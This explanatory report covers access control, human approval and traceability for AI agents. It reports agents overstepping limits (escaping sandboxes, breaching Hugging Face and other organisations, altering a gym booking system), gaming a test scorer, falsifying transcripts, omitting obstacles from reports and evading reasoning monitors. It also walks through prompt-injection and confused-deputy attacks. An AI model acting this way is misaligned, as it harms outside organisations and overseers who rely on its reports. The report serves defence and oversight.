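The approval system itself adds little delay. In tests on a laptop, Kodathala and colleagues measured a median of 3.5 milliseconds to return a request that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the passkey's signature. These figures exclude network delay and the time the engineer takes to respond.

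Kodathala and colleagues also used a proof tool to check that the gateway carries out only what the person approved. The proof assumes that the person decides from the trusted part of the card, that only the phone's owner can register its first passkey, and that the web page shows the same request that it asks the phone to sign. The third assumption is necessary because the phone signs the hash without displaying the request it represents. When the researchers dropped any one of these assumptions, the tool found an attack. Good engineering can secure the second and third, but the first depends on how people read the card.

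Existing products fall short of this design. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten systems for running agents. In eight of them, they could test whether an action could change after a person had approved it, and in four it could. In seven, they could check whether the system limited the number of approval requests in a run, and none did.

### What each mechanism leaves open

The log request uses several mechanisms together, because each one covers only some routes to more access.

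| Mechanism | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the right to grant rights | The agent adds itself to an administrators' group | The agent uses a forgotten password or a more privileged program |
| Checking policy at every call | The agent relies on an approval that is out of date, or acts outside the rules | The rules contain mistakes, or the agent misuses an allowed action |
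| Mandatory access control over tools and data flows | Untrusted material leads to a sensitive action, even through another agent | Someone labels a tool wrongly |
| Isolating the runtime | The agent reaches neighbouring systems and agents | The agent does harm through a connection it needs |
| Temporary elevation | The agent keeps access after the task ends | The agent misuses the access before it expires |
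| Approval that the agent can't produce | The agent approves its own request | A person approves something harmful |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate two of these mechanisms with an invented customer-support agent. The company checks the agent's access only at start-up and barely separates it from the agents for billing and refunds. An intruder compromises a scheduling tool that the agent uses. Because the agent keeps relying on its stored permissions, the intruder can use account functions that should have needed a fresh check, then move to the billing and refund agents and manipulate money. Checking access on every call would have helped prevent the misuse of account functions, and isolating the agents would have helped stop the intruder from moving between them.

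Mandatory access control applies central rules to every program, and no program can waive them. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a version for AI agents. It labels each tool by what the tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether the tool's output is private or trustworthy. While the agents work, SEAgent graphs how information moves among users, agents, tools and databases, and its rules forbid certain paths through the graph.

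In one demonstration, a user installs a web-browsing agent with hidden instructions to ask a smart-lock agent to open the front door. The browsing agent can't operate the lock, but the smart-lock agent can, and it complies. Checking the smart-lock agent's own permissions wouldn't prevent this "confused deputy" attack, because that agent is allowed to open the door. SEAgent detects the path from an unverified agent through the smart-lock agent to a highly sensitive tool, and blocks the last step.

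The same approach can block legitimate tasks. For example, a homeowner might ask an agent to admit a visitor whose identity number is in a message. A rule that stops messages from influencing the lock would block a burglar's message, but it would also keep the visitor out. SEAgent can ask the user in such cases, but a homeowner in a hurry could choose "Always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent exception and widens the agents' access. SEAgent also allows any action that matches no rule, so it does not block risks that nobody anticipated.

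### Progent and the policy that can only shrink

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that sits between an agent and its tools and blocks any action its rules don't allow. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and writes rules that allow only the actions the task seems to need, down to details such as a message's recipient. As the agent gathers more information, the model proposes changes to the rules.

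The model's proposals don't take effect unchecked. Let A(P) be the set of actions that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

If the new policy would allow any action that the old one blocked, Progent treats it as an expansion that needs approval. This applies the rule of attenuation to one agent over time. Progent compares the policies with an SMT solver, a conventional program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The solver only compares two written policies, so it isn't limited by the older result that no algorithm can always predict how rights will spread.

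In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy only lets the agent find that email. One task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on the chat service Slack, so the agent needs permission to read emails and post messages, which is an expansion. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent automatically limits posting to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model follows it and proposes permission to send email, the solver identifies the change as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

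Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. They compared several ways of handling changes to those policies.

| Handling of policy changes | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| Keep the first policy throughout | 2.5% |
| Accept every expansion | 1.0% |
| Refuse every expansion | Slightly below 1.0% |
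| A security-conscious person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first policy, which the model writes before it has read anything hostile. Approval of expansions, the step the ban on self-escalation concerns, accounts for roughly the last percentage point. Approval would probably matter more in long, open-ended jobs, where it is harder to tell from the user's request what the agent will need.

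Shi and colleagues got their main result, the fall to 1.0%, by accepting every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The most extensively tested arrangement would therefore break the rule requiring human approval. Their 0% for human review assumes a reviewer who would never allow unrestricted payments and would reject any attempt to add a malicious address. That is what an ideal reviewer could achieve with Progent, and most real reviewers would do worse.

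Progent kept the agents about as useful as before. On ASB, a second benchmark with ten kinds of agent, it cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%, again with little loss of completed tasks. Most of the remaining failures involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Handwritten rules brought the rate to 0%, although *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that writing such rules is error-prone. Shi and colleagues don't report how much delay Progent adds. Progent calls a language model to write the first policy and to update it, so the delay is probably longer than a rule check takes.

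Tests of Progent included attacks adapted to the defence, which are the most informative kind of test. Three types of attack, one generated by an automated attack tool, tried to influence the model that updates the policy. Progent accepted every expansion the model proposed. These attacks succeeded only slightly more often than ordinary attacks.

Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel, arguing that even a person couldn't spot the manipulation. This limit is fair for a system that controls privileges, but a customer booked into the wrong hotel would still consider it a failure.

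### SEAgent and the price of isolation

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each tool in its own isolated environment. They used AgentDojo to test the systems against attacks, and API-Bank to measure usefulness. API-Bank's tasks require agents to call the right tools with the right details.

| Measure | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
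|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Correct tool use, tasks with one tool | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% |
| Correct tool use, tasks with two tools | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% |
| Correct tool use, tasks with three or more tools | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% |
| Highest rate of false alarms | Not applicable | 18.31% | 5.13% |
| Average time, tasks with three or more tools | 15.54 s | 64.42 s | 12.79 s |

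IsolateGPT stopped nearly all of the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, but on tasks with two tools its accuracy was less than half that of the unprotected agent. Attacks that planted hostile instructions in a database its central planner consulted succeeded between 43% and 55% of the time, because the isolation didn't cover what the planner read. SEAgent stopped all of these database attacks and every attack in the InjecAgent benchmark.

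SEAgent's rule checks took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average, but its memory component slowed the agent more and reduced its accuracy. This component clears an agent's working text after each round and brings back only selected entries. With it switched on, accuracy on API-Bank averaged 68.29%, compared with 72.97% for the unprotected agent. On tasks with two tools, accuracy fell from 74.39% to 50%. Average times rose from about 2 seconds to between 3 and 6 seconds.

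The 0% attack success rate is weaker evidence than it seems. A system that refused every action would also stop every attack, so the rate means little without the number of tasks completed on the same benchmark. Ji and colleagues report usefulness only on other benchmarks. SEAgent's rules restrict agents from reading outside material and then acting on it, which many AgentDojo tasks require. The paper's main text also reports no attacks adapted to SEAgent and doesn't name the model behind the agents. An attacker who knew the labels would look for a harmful action that uses only low-sensitivity tools. The evidence on confused deputies is weaker still, since it consists of only the smart-lock case.

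### How much restriction costs

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system that places three components between the agent and the computer: a policy gate, a separate program that carries out actions, and an auditor. Each approval covers only the exact bytes that will run. On a benchmark of 313 cases, attack success fell from 98.3% with direct execution to 7.7% with the system. The system also wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions.

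When most actions are harmless, those rates produce far more mistaken refusals than missed harmful actions. If a company's agents proposed 1,000 actions in a day and 10 were harmful, the system would let through about one of the 10 and refuse about 110 of the 990 legitimate actions. Staff who had to deal with that many mistaken refusals every day would soon ask for looser rules. A benchmark built mainly around attacks can hide how often a system would refuse legitimate actions in ordinary use.

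How much a defence helps also depends on how well the model resists attacks without it. GPT-4o is an old model, and some newer ones resist most of these attacks unaided. Shi and colleagues found that 6.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 with no defence and 0.5% with Progent, a much smaller absolute reduction than for GPT-4o. *AgentCap* (2026), a system that checks authorisation at every tool call, accounts for this by testing GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4 on identical tasks with and without protection. The tests record completed tasks as well as successful attacks. They also restore two travel attacks that a competing system's published code leaves out, so that both systems face the same 949 cases. A company choosing a defence should ask for results in this form for the model it plans to use.

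### How often people approve what they shouldn't

When a system sends a decision to a person, that person's mistakes count toward the system's failure rate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured such mistakes in 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. The user's goals required 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond those goals.

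One group of 34 people had to approve or deny each of the assistant's actions. They approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task, although the screen described each one in plain language. Approval was highest for calling the airport to confirm a flight (88.2%) and lowest for announcing publicly that the user was travelling (20.6%). More than a third of the group let the assistant read the user's private messages.

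Some participants may have read the request to call the airport and thought it a good idea, so the 40% approval rate doesn't measure how often people approved requests without reading them. The approval rate for the other six actions is still high, at 32.4%. The simulation put no real money or data at risk, so participants had less reason to be careful than an engineer guarding a payment service. But they had only 18 decisions to make, and an engineer may face hundreds.

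A second group of 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions that came up. Yan found that this group blocked less than the group that judged every action. The comparison is imperfect because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone, but it does not support the idea that users make better decisions after writing their own rules.

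Evidence from real use supports this, though it can't supply a rate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust.

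#### What the approver sees

The wording of the request can matter more than the approver's diligence, because an agent that describes its own action can leave out the harmful part. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models acting as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw a card that the gateway had written from the actual request.

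With the better card, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test cards contained placeholder text that looked suspicious. Without those refusals, the rate would have been 2%. The experiment involved no human approvers, so it doesn't show that people would improve as much, but it does show that the description alone often lacks the information needed for a good decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a single line with the raw command.

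Even an accurate card may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a person may need to know about more than the action itself. If the website agent asks to publish a file, the card can correctly name the file and its destination, but the engineer would also need to know that the agent had copied customers' addresses into the file an hour earlier.

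Kodathala and colleagues found that approval on a separate phone gave no measurable protection beyond a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer. But none of their attacks took over that computer's display, which is when a separate phone should help most. The phone's signature also proves to an investigator which key was used to approve the action.

#### Repeated requests

An agent that may ask again has more than one chance. If a person approves an improper request with probability p, and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one approval in k requests is

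1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At Yan's rate of 40.3%, an agent that made three improper requests would have about a 79% chance of getting at least one approved. This assumes the decisions are independent, but a person who has refused twice may become suspicious or, as NIST staff fear, may give in to make the requests stop.

Kodathala and colleagues' gateway limits each session to one pending request and locks the agent out after three refusals. Flooding a simulated human approver with requests succeeded every time without such limits and 45% to 60% of the time with them. These rates depend on the researchers' assumptions about how often a person overlooks a suspicious detail.

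The same gateway lets a person tick "allow similar", which also approves similar later requests within limits on recipients, amounts and time. In a simulation where the approver was careless 30% of the time, this option raised one attack's success rate from 30% to 70%, because a single careless click also approved the requests that followed.

### The workload

Daily approval time is the number of agents multiplied by the requests each makes per day and the time spent on each request. Yan's participants took 142 seconds over 18 decisions, or about eight seconds per decision. Suppose a company has 200 agents that each ask for extra access five times a day, or 1,000 requests in total. The table compares the pace of Yan's participants with two minutes per request, an assumed time for checking what the agent is doing and why it needs the access.

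| Requests that reach a person each day | At 8 seconds each | At 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 33 hours 20 minutes |
| 300 | 40 minutes | 10 hours |
| 60 | 8 minutes | 2 hours |

Reviewing all 1,000 requests properly would take more than four people working full time. One person could review them all by spending eight seconds on each, but at that pace Yan's participants let through 40% of the actions they should have questioned. If 10 of the 1,000 requests were improper, the reviewer would approve about four of them every day.

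The last row assumes that software settles 94% of the 1,000 requests, leaving 60. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy changes were expansions that needed approval. A company can't count on the same share, because the other 94% of changes in those tests left the agent's access the same or narrower, whereas all 1,000 requests in the table are for more access. To get down to 60, the company would have to let software grant some of them.

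### Should software approve low-risk requests?

Automatic approval is meant to save human attention for the decisions that need it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which fixed rules first block dangerous actions, further rules approve low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The system rates risk by how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. Without such a filter, users may turn off approval altogether, as in the 80 reports of damaged files, and then nobody reviews even the most dangerous actions.

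Yan's study tested a version of this with a third group. A language model screened the 18 actions and allowed eight, all of which the task required. It sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. But the participants approved 46.1% of the out-of-task actions, a slightly higher share than in the group that judged all 18 actions. Having fewer prompts saved time but didn't improve decisions in a session of a few minutes. Fatigue may take longer to build up, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit over a working day.

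The objection to automatic approval is that it removes the human the rule relies on. If software decides which requests are low-risk and misjudges one, an agent can widen its access without anyone knowing. Such misjudgements can be frequent. Yan also tested a language model that sorted tools into categories such as spending and deleting, so that a user's rules could apply to them. The model let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Sending its least confident answers to a person reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes.

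The company can resolve part of this disagreement by separating written rules from case-by-case judgement. A clearly limited rule from someone entitled to grant the access counts as human approval in advance, and a program only has to check whether a request fits it. A language model's judgement that a request looks harmless doesn't count as human approval, even if the model is usually right.

Models could still be useful under the ban if they could refuse requests but not grant them. The 98% that Kodathala and colleagues report suggests that a model with an accurate card would remove many bad requests before a tired person saw them. A mistaken refusal would delay the agent, and any bad request the model missed would still go to the engineer, as it would have without the model. One risk is that the engineer starts to assume that anything the model passes is safe.

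Written rules suit access that is narrow, brief and easy to describe. The hardest part of writing them is judging what counts as low-risk. Read-only access can still be risky even though it changes nothing, because a leak can't be undone. The shop could reasonably let its website agent read error logs for 20 minutes at a time without asking for approval, if someone had first checked that the logs contained no passwords or card numbers.

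## Where have traceability and privilege limits failed in practice?

Most of the evidence on blocking escalation comes from benchmarks, where a failure harms nobody. But in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that agents under test had acted against real organisations. Ordinary businesses also had problems with agents' credentials and permissions. Four facts about each case bear on the two rules: what the agent reached, whose identity it used, how long it took to connect the act to the organisation running the agent (its operator), and whether the failure lay in the identifier, the credential, the record of delegation, the sponsor or the limit on access.

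### The Hugging Face breach

Over three days in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the breach in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their account.

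The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It relied on sandboxes, isolated environments without internet access, to contain the agents. The agents could fetch software packages from an internal server, and until early July many of them logged in with the same credential.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages for others on the package server. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Many of the messages were about fooling the program that scored the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that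 about 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's report puts more weight on a search for ready-made solutions. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

#### What the agents reached, and as whom

On 10 July, an agent found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents to use. Using these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production workers, the programs that process datasets for its users. They took full control of at least one machine, copied four private code repositories, and reached the company's internal messaging service. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters,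 which are groups of machines managed together.

The agents first acted as users whose credentials had leaked, and later used Hugging Face's own production credentials, which they had taken from its servers. An accurate log of those requests would therefore have listed a user or one of Hugging Face's own programs as the source, neither of which can be traced to OpenAI.

#### Nine days to find the operator

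| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an earlier message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, responders find that someone has gained administrator rights on the package server. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
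| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI's responders back to ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the breach to its own agents and informs Hugging Face |
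| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents kept in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

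Luck also played a part. The 19 July alert concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems and had nothing to do with Hugging Face. Without that second attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to investigate.

#### Which links failed

The limit on access failed first, because the package server gave the agents a way out of their sandboxes. OpenAI closed one route on 5 and 6 July, but the agents had found another by 8 July. Credentials failed at both companies, because leaked tokens at Hugging Face worked for anyone who presented them and the shared credential at OpenAI could not be used to tell one agent from another.

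The agents made up names for themselves instead. One called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, and another with the same task chose a variant so that the others could tell them apart. Wijk and colleagues first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and didn't learn until their third visit that it was an agent's name. Names that agents invent and can change are of little use to investigators who have no independent record to check them against.

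The agents' own records were not fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be true if they concern different copies of the record. Either way, they are a reason to keep a log that the agent can't access.

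In the most serious failure, OpenAI acted much like an absent sponsor. On 27 June, its responders knew which test the activity came from, so a better identifier would have helped them little, but nobody stopped the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages.

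OpenAI is now writing rules on who may pause or end a test. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made that estimate after the breach, when it knew what to look for.

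### Other breaches during tests

An OpenAI agent also broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the agent read both public and non-public files, as Australia's prime minister confirmed in September. The access took place in June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Help Net Security doesn't specify whose identity the agent used. The access limit failed, and the slow notification was a separate failure by people, not of traceability, because OpenAI already knew that its agent was responsible at least ten days before it told the government.

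Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems. According to Help Net Security, a configuration error had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. The access limit failed here too, since the barrier the testers relied on was not there. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dates the earliest of these tests to April. Google also disclosed a test breach months after it happened.

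AISI, which tests AI models for the British government, found its own incident much faster. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a challenge inside a simulated network and had internet access to download tools. One agent left the simulation and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

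The agent began acting on 25 July, and on 28 July AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff traced the data to one run and stopped every run of the test within an hour of the alert. To anyone outside AISI, the requests appeared to come from real people, but those people did not exist. Account names also did not reliably identify a single agent, because one agent left instructions for reusing its accounts and later agents followed them.

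The limits of the agents' authority were also unclear. AISI meant to authorise attacks only on the simulated network. But OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models, points out that nobody had told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed. AISI acknowledges this and adds that in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. CyberScoop reports that a private testing firm disclosed similar behaviour at about the same time.

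The next table shows when each operator discovered what its agents had done and when it told anyone else.

| Case | When the agents acted | When the operator discovered it | When the operator disclosed it | First act to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July to Hugging Face, 21 July to the public | 9 days |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | August | 10 September to the government | 1 to 3 months |
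| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | 30 July to the public | At most 4 months |
| Open-source project (AISI) | 25–28 July | 28 July | Later, after telling GitHub, which hosts the project | 3 days |

AISI's delay was short partly because the agent's use of an anonymity network set off a general security alarm. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test while it ran, so a less conspicuous agent might have gone unnoticed for longer. The table covers only breaches that operators found and chose to disclose, so the typical delay across all breaches could be much longer.

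### Failures in ordinary deployments

AI developers' tests are unusual, because the developers remove safeguards on purpose. The next three cases come from products that companies and consumers use.

#### Salesloft Drift

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its maker, Salesloft, held tokens that connected Drift to other systems, including the customer records that its clients kept with Salesforce. An intruder stole these tokens in August 2025. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that month that the intruder had used them to copy clients' data from 8 August until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

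The intruder used a stolen token to act under Drift's identity, and Drift had permission to read the records. A client who checked the log could have identified the integration and called the company behind it, but could not have traced the intruder from the log. Drift didn't raise its own privileges, so a ban on self-escalation would not have applied. The failure was in the credential, and a token that worked only from Drift's own servers, like the tokens Google Cloud now ties to an agent's runtime, would have been much less useful to the thief.

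#### The Agent ID Administrator role in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role so that staff could manage the identities of AI agents and nothing else. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, by Silverfort, a company that sells identity security, describes a flaw in the role. Anyone with the role could become the owner of almost any program's account in their organization's directory, add a credential and sign in as that program. In Silverfort's demonstration, a test user took over a program with the highest administrative role. Silverfort describes no real attack.

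The likely cause is that Entra builds agent identities on the same kind of record as accounts for ordinary programs, and a permission meant for one covered both. The problem was easy to miss because the screen where administrators assign the role did not label it privileged, though Microsoft's documentation did, and a change of owner looks routine in the log. After the takeover, the log would list the attacker's actions under the program's name, so an investigator would have to go back to the change of owner to find the person responsible.

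Silverfort found the flaw on 24 February 2026 and reported it on 1 March. Microsoft confirmed it on 26 March and finished fixing it on 9 April, 44 days after discovery. Microsoft also paid Silverfort a reward and agreed to correct the screen. The Hacker News (2026) reports that trying to use the role this way now produces an error message.

About 99% of the customer environments Silverfort examined had at least one highly privileged program account, and slightly more than half used agent identities. Few had assigned the new role, so few were exposed at the time. The failure is still significant because the access limit broke in the system companies use to govern their agents. An accurate register of agents and sponsors would not have revealed the failure.

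#### The gym booking

On 11 August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) published a notice about an ABC News report on an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

The notice does not name the assistant, its maker or its user, and it does not explain how anyone traced the booking. The assistant may have used the user's own gym account, in which case the gym's log would show one customer changing another customer's place. ASD stresses that the user had not explicitly approved that change. The user's request failed to limit how the assistant could get a place, and the gym's software failed to block a change that no customer should be able to make. The gym is responsible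 for fixing the software, since a person with enough skill might have done the same.

### Do models stay within their authorised scope?

Operators would depend less on access limits if models reliably kept to the task. The AISI incident provides a rough measure of how often they fail to do so on the real internet. AISI ran its challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions across ten runs. These actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (about 21%), one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. The runs were not independent, because some agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind.

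AISI then built a simulation to test for such behaviour and published the results on 28 September. For the test, AISI disabled the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on outside software in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. As in the real incident, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers. Astra still occasionally completed an attack even when AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope.

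Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply with instructions to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Under the second rule, such a reply can't authorise anything, because no human has made a decision.

AISI found Astra much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but OpenAI claimed the opposite when it launched Astra. According to OpenAI's figures, quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* by the security vendor Socket, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both findings can be right, since a model may respect a clearly named target in one test and stray in another that offers more tempting routes.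 An operator therefore can't use a single score to decide how far to trust a model with access.

AISI regards the artificial setting as the main weakness of its simulation, because Astra may have noticed signs that nothing was real and behaved differently. AISI concludes only that such behaviour is possible outside a simulation. This is a cautious conclusion, since agents had already done much the same thing on the real internet in July.

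Instructions do make a difference. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' agents get. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell by a factor of more than 100. Cutting the number of agents on the July message board by a factor of 100 would still have left about 12, and a single agent was enough to find the 14 credentials.

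OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it was dissatisfied with how well the model did at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Inaccurate reporting matters for traceability too, because users often learn what an agent did from its own summary.

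OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, excerpts the model's system card, which is OpenAI's own account of its tests. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as its developers intend, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI chose that kind of monitoring as one of its main remedies after the Hugging Face breach.

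The newest results measure the models' ability, not their restraint. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported in December that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had planted no route into this network, so the models had to find one. The models again ran without their usual safeguards, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Still, the Hugging Face breach began when less capable models found a way past a single barrier, so operators have good reason to put several independent barriers around the new models.

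### Would an identifier and a named sponsor have helped?

| Case | A unique identifier for each agent | A named sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Would have helped OpenAI sort its agents, but Hugging Face very little | Might have prevented the breach by stopping the test in June or early July |
| Medicare portal | Might have shortened the search | Might have shortened the wait before the government heard |
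| Anthropic's tests | Might have shortened the search | Might have prevented the breaches by checking the test's internet connection |
| AISI's test | Would have changed little | Might have stopped the agent a day or two sooner by watching the run |
| Salesloft Drift | Would have changed nothing | Might have sped up the revocation slightly |
| Entra role | Would have changed nothing | Would have changed nothing |
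| Gym booking | Might have helped the gym find the user | Would have changed little |

An identifier does not prevent these harms, and it shortens the search for the source only if it reaches the victim's log. At Hugging Face, an identifier in the agents' own credentials probably would have stayed at OpenAI and never reached the log, because the agents used other people's credentials and sent many requests through outside services.

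OpenAI could have signed all outgoing requests, as it does for ChatGPT agent. But it believed that these test agents could not reach the internet, and few engineers would set up signatures for traffic they think is impossible. Anthropic's testers were in the same position. An operator can avoid this problem by signing everything that leaves its network, whether or not it expects an agent to have sent it. If OpenAI had done this in June, the Medicare portal's staff would have known which company to call as soon as they noticed the intrusion.

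In the Hugging Face case, how much a sponsor would have helped depends on who the sponsor was. The people OpenAI had on call in June looked at the evidence and let the test continue, and a sponsor with the same information might have done the same. A sponsor who knew what ExploitGym was supposed to do would have been better able to see that agents messaging one another was not part of the test. That sponsor would also have needed the power to stop the test without first proving that harm was likely. Because the test involved tens of thousands of agents, the sponsor would have had to answer for the test as a whole rather than for each agent.

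At AISI, the search took minutes once the alarm was raised, so neither rule could have shortened it much. Monitoring between 25 and 28 July would have helped more. In the Drift case, each client already knew which product had read its records and which company made it. A contact at Salesloft with authority to revoke tokens immediately might have protected some data, if either company had noticed the theft earlier.

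In the Entra case, a company could have given every agent its own identifier and a diligent sponsor and still been exposed, because the flaw was in an administrator role, which Microsoft had to narrow.

The gym's problem is smaller and probably more typical of what consumers' agents will do. With an identifier, the gym could have confirmed that an assistant made the change and perhaps asked its maker to stop it from happening again. The assistant's user was already the obvious person to ask, but had not known what it was doing. The customer who lost a place on the waiting list needed the booking software to refuse the change, or the gym to notice it in time to restore the place.
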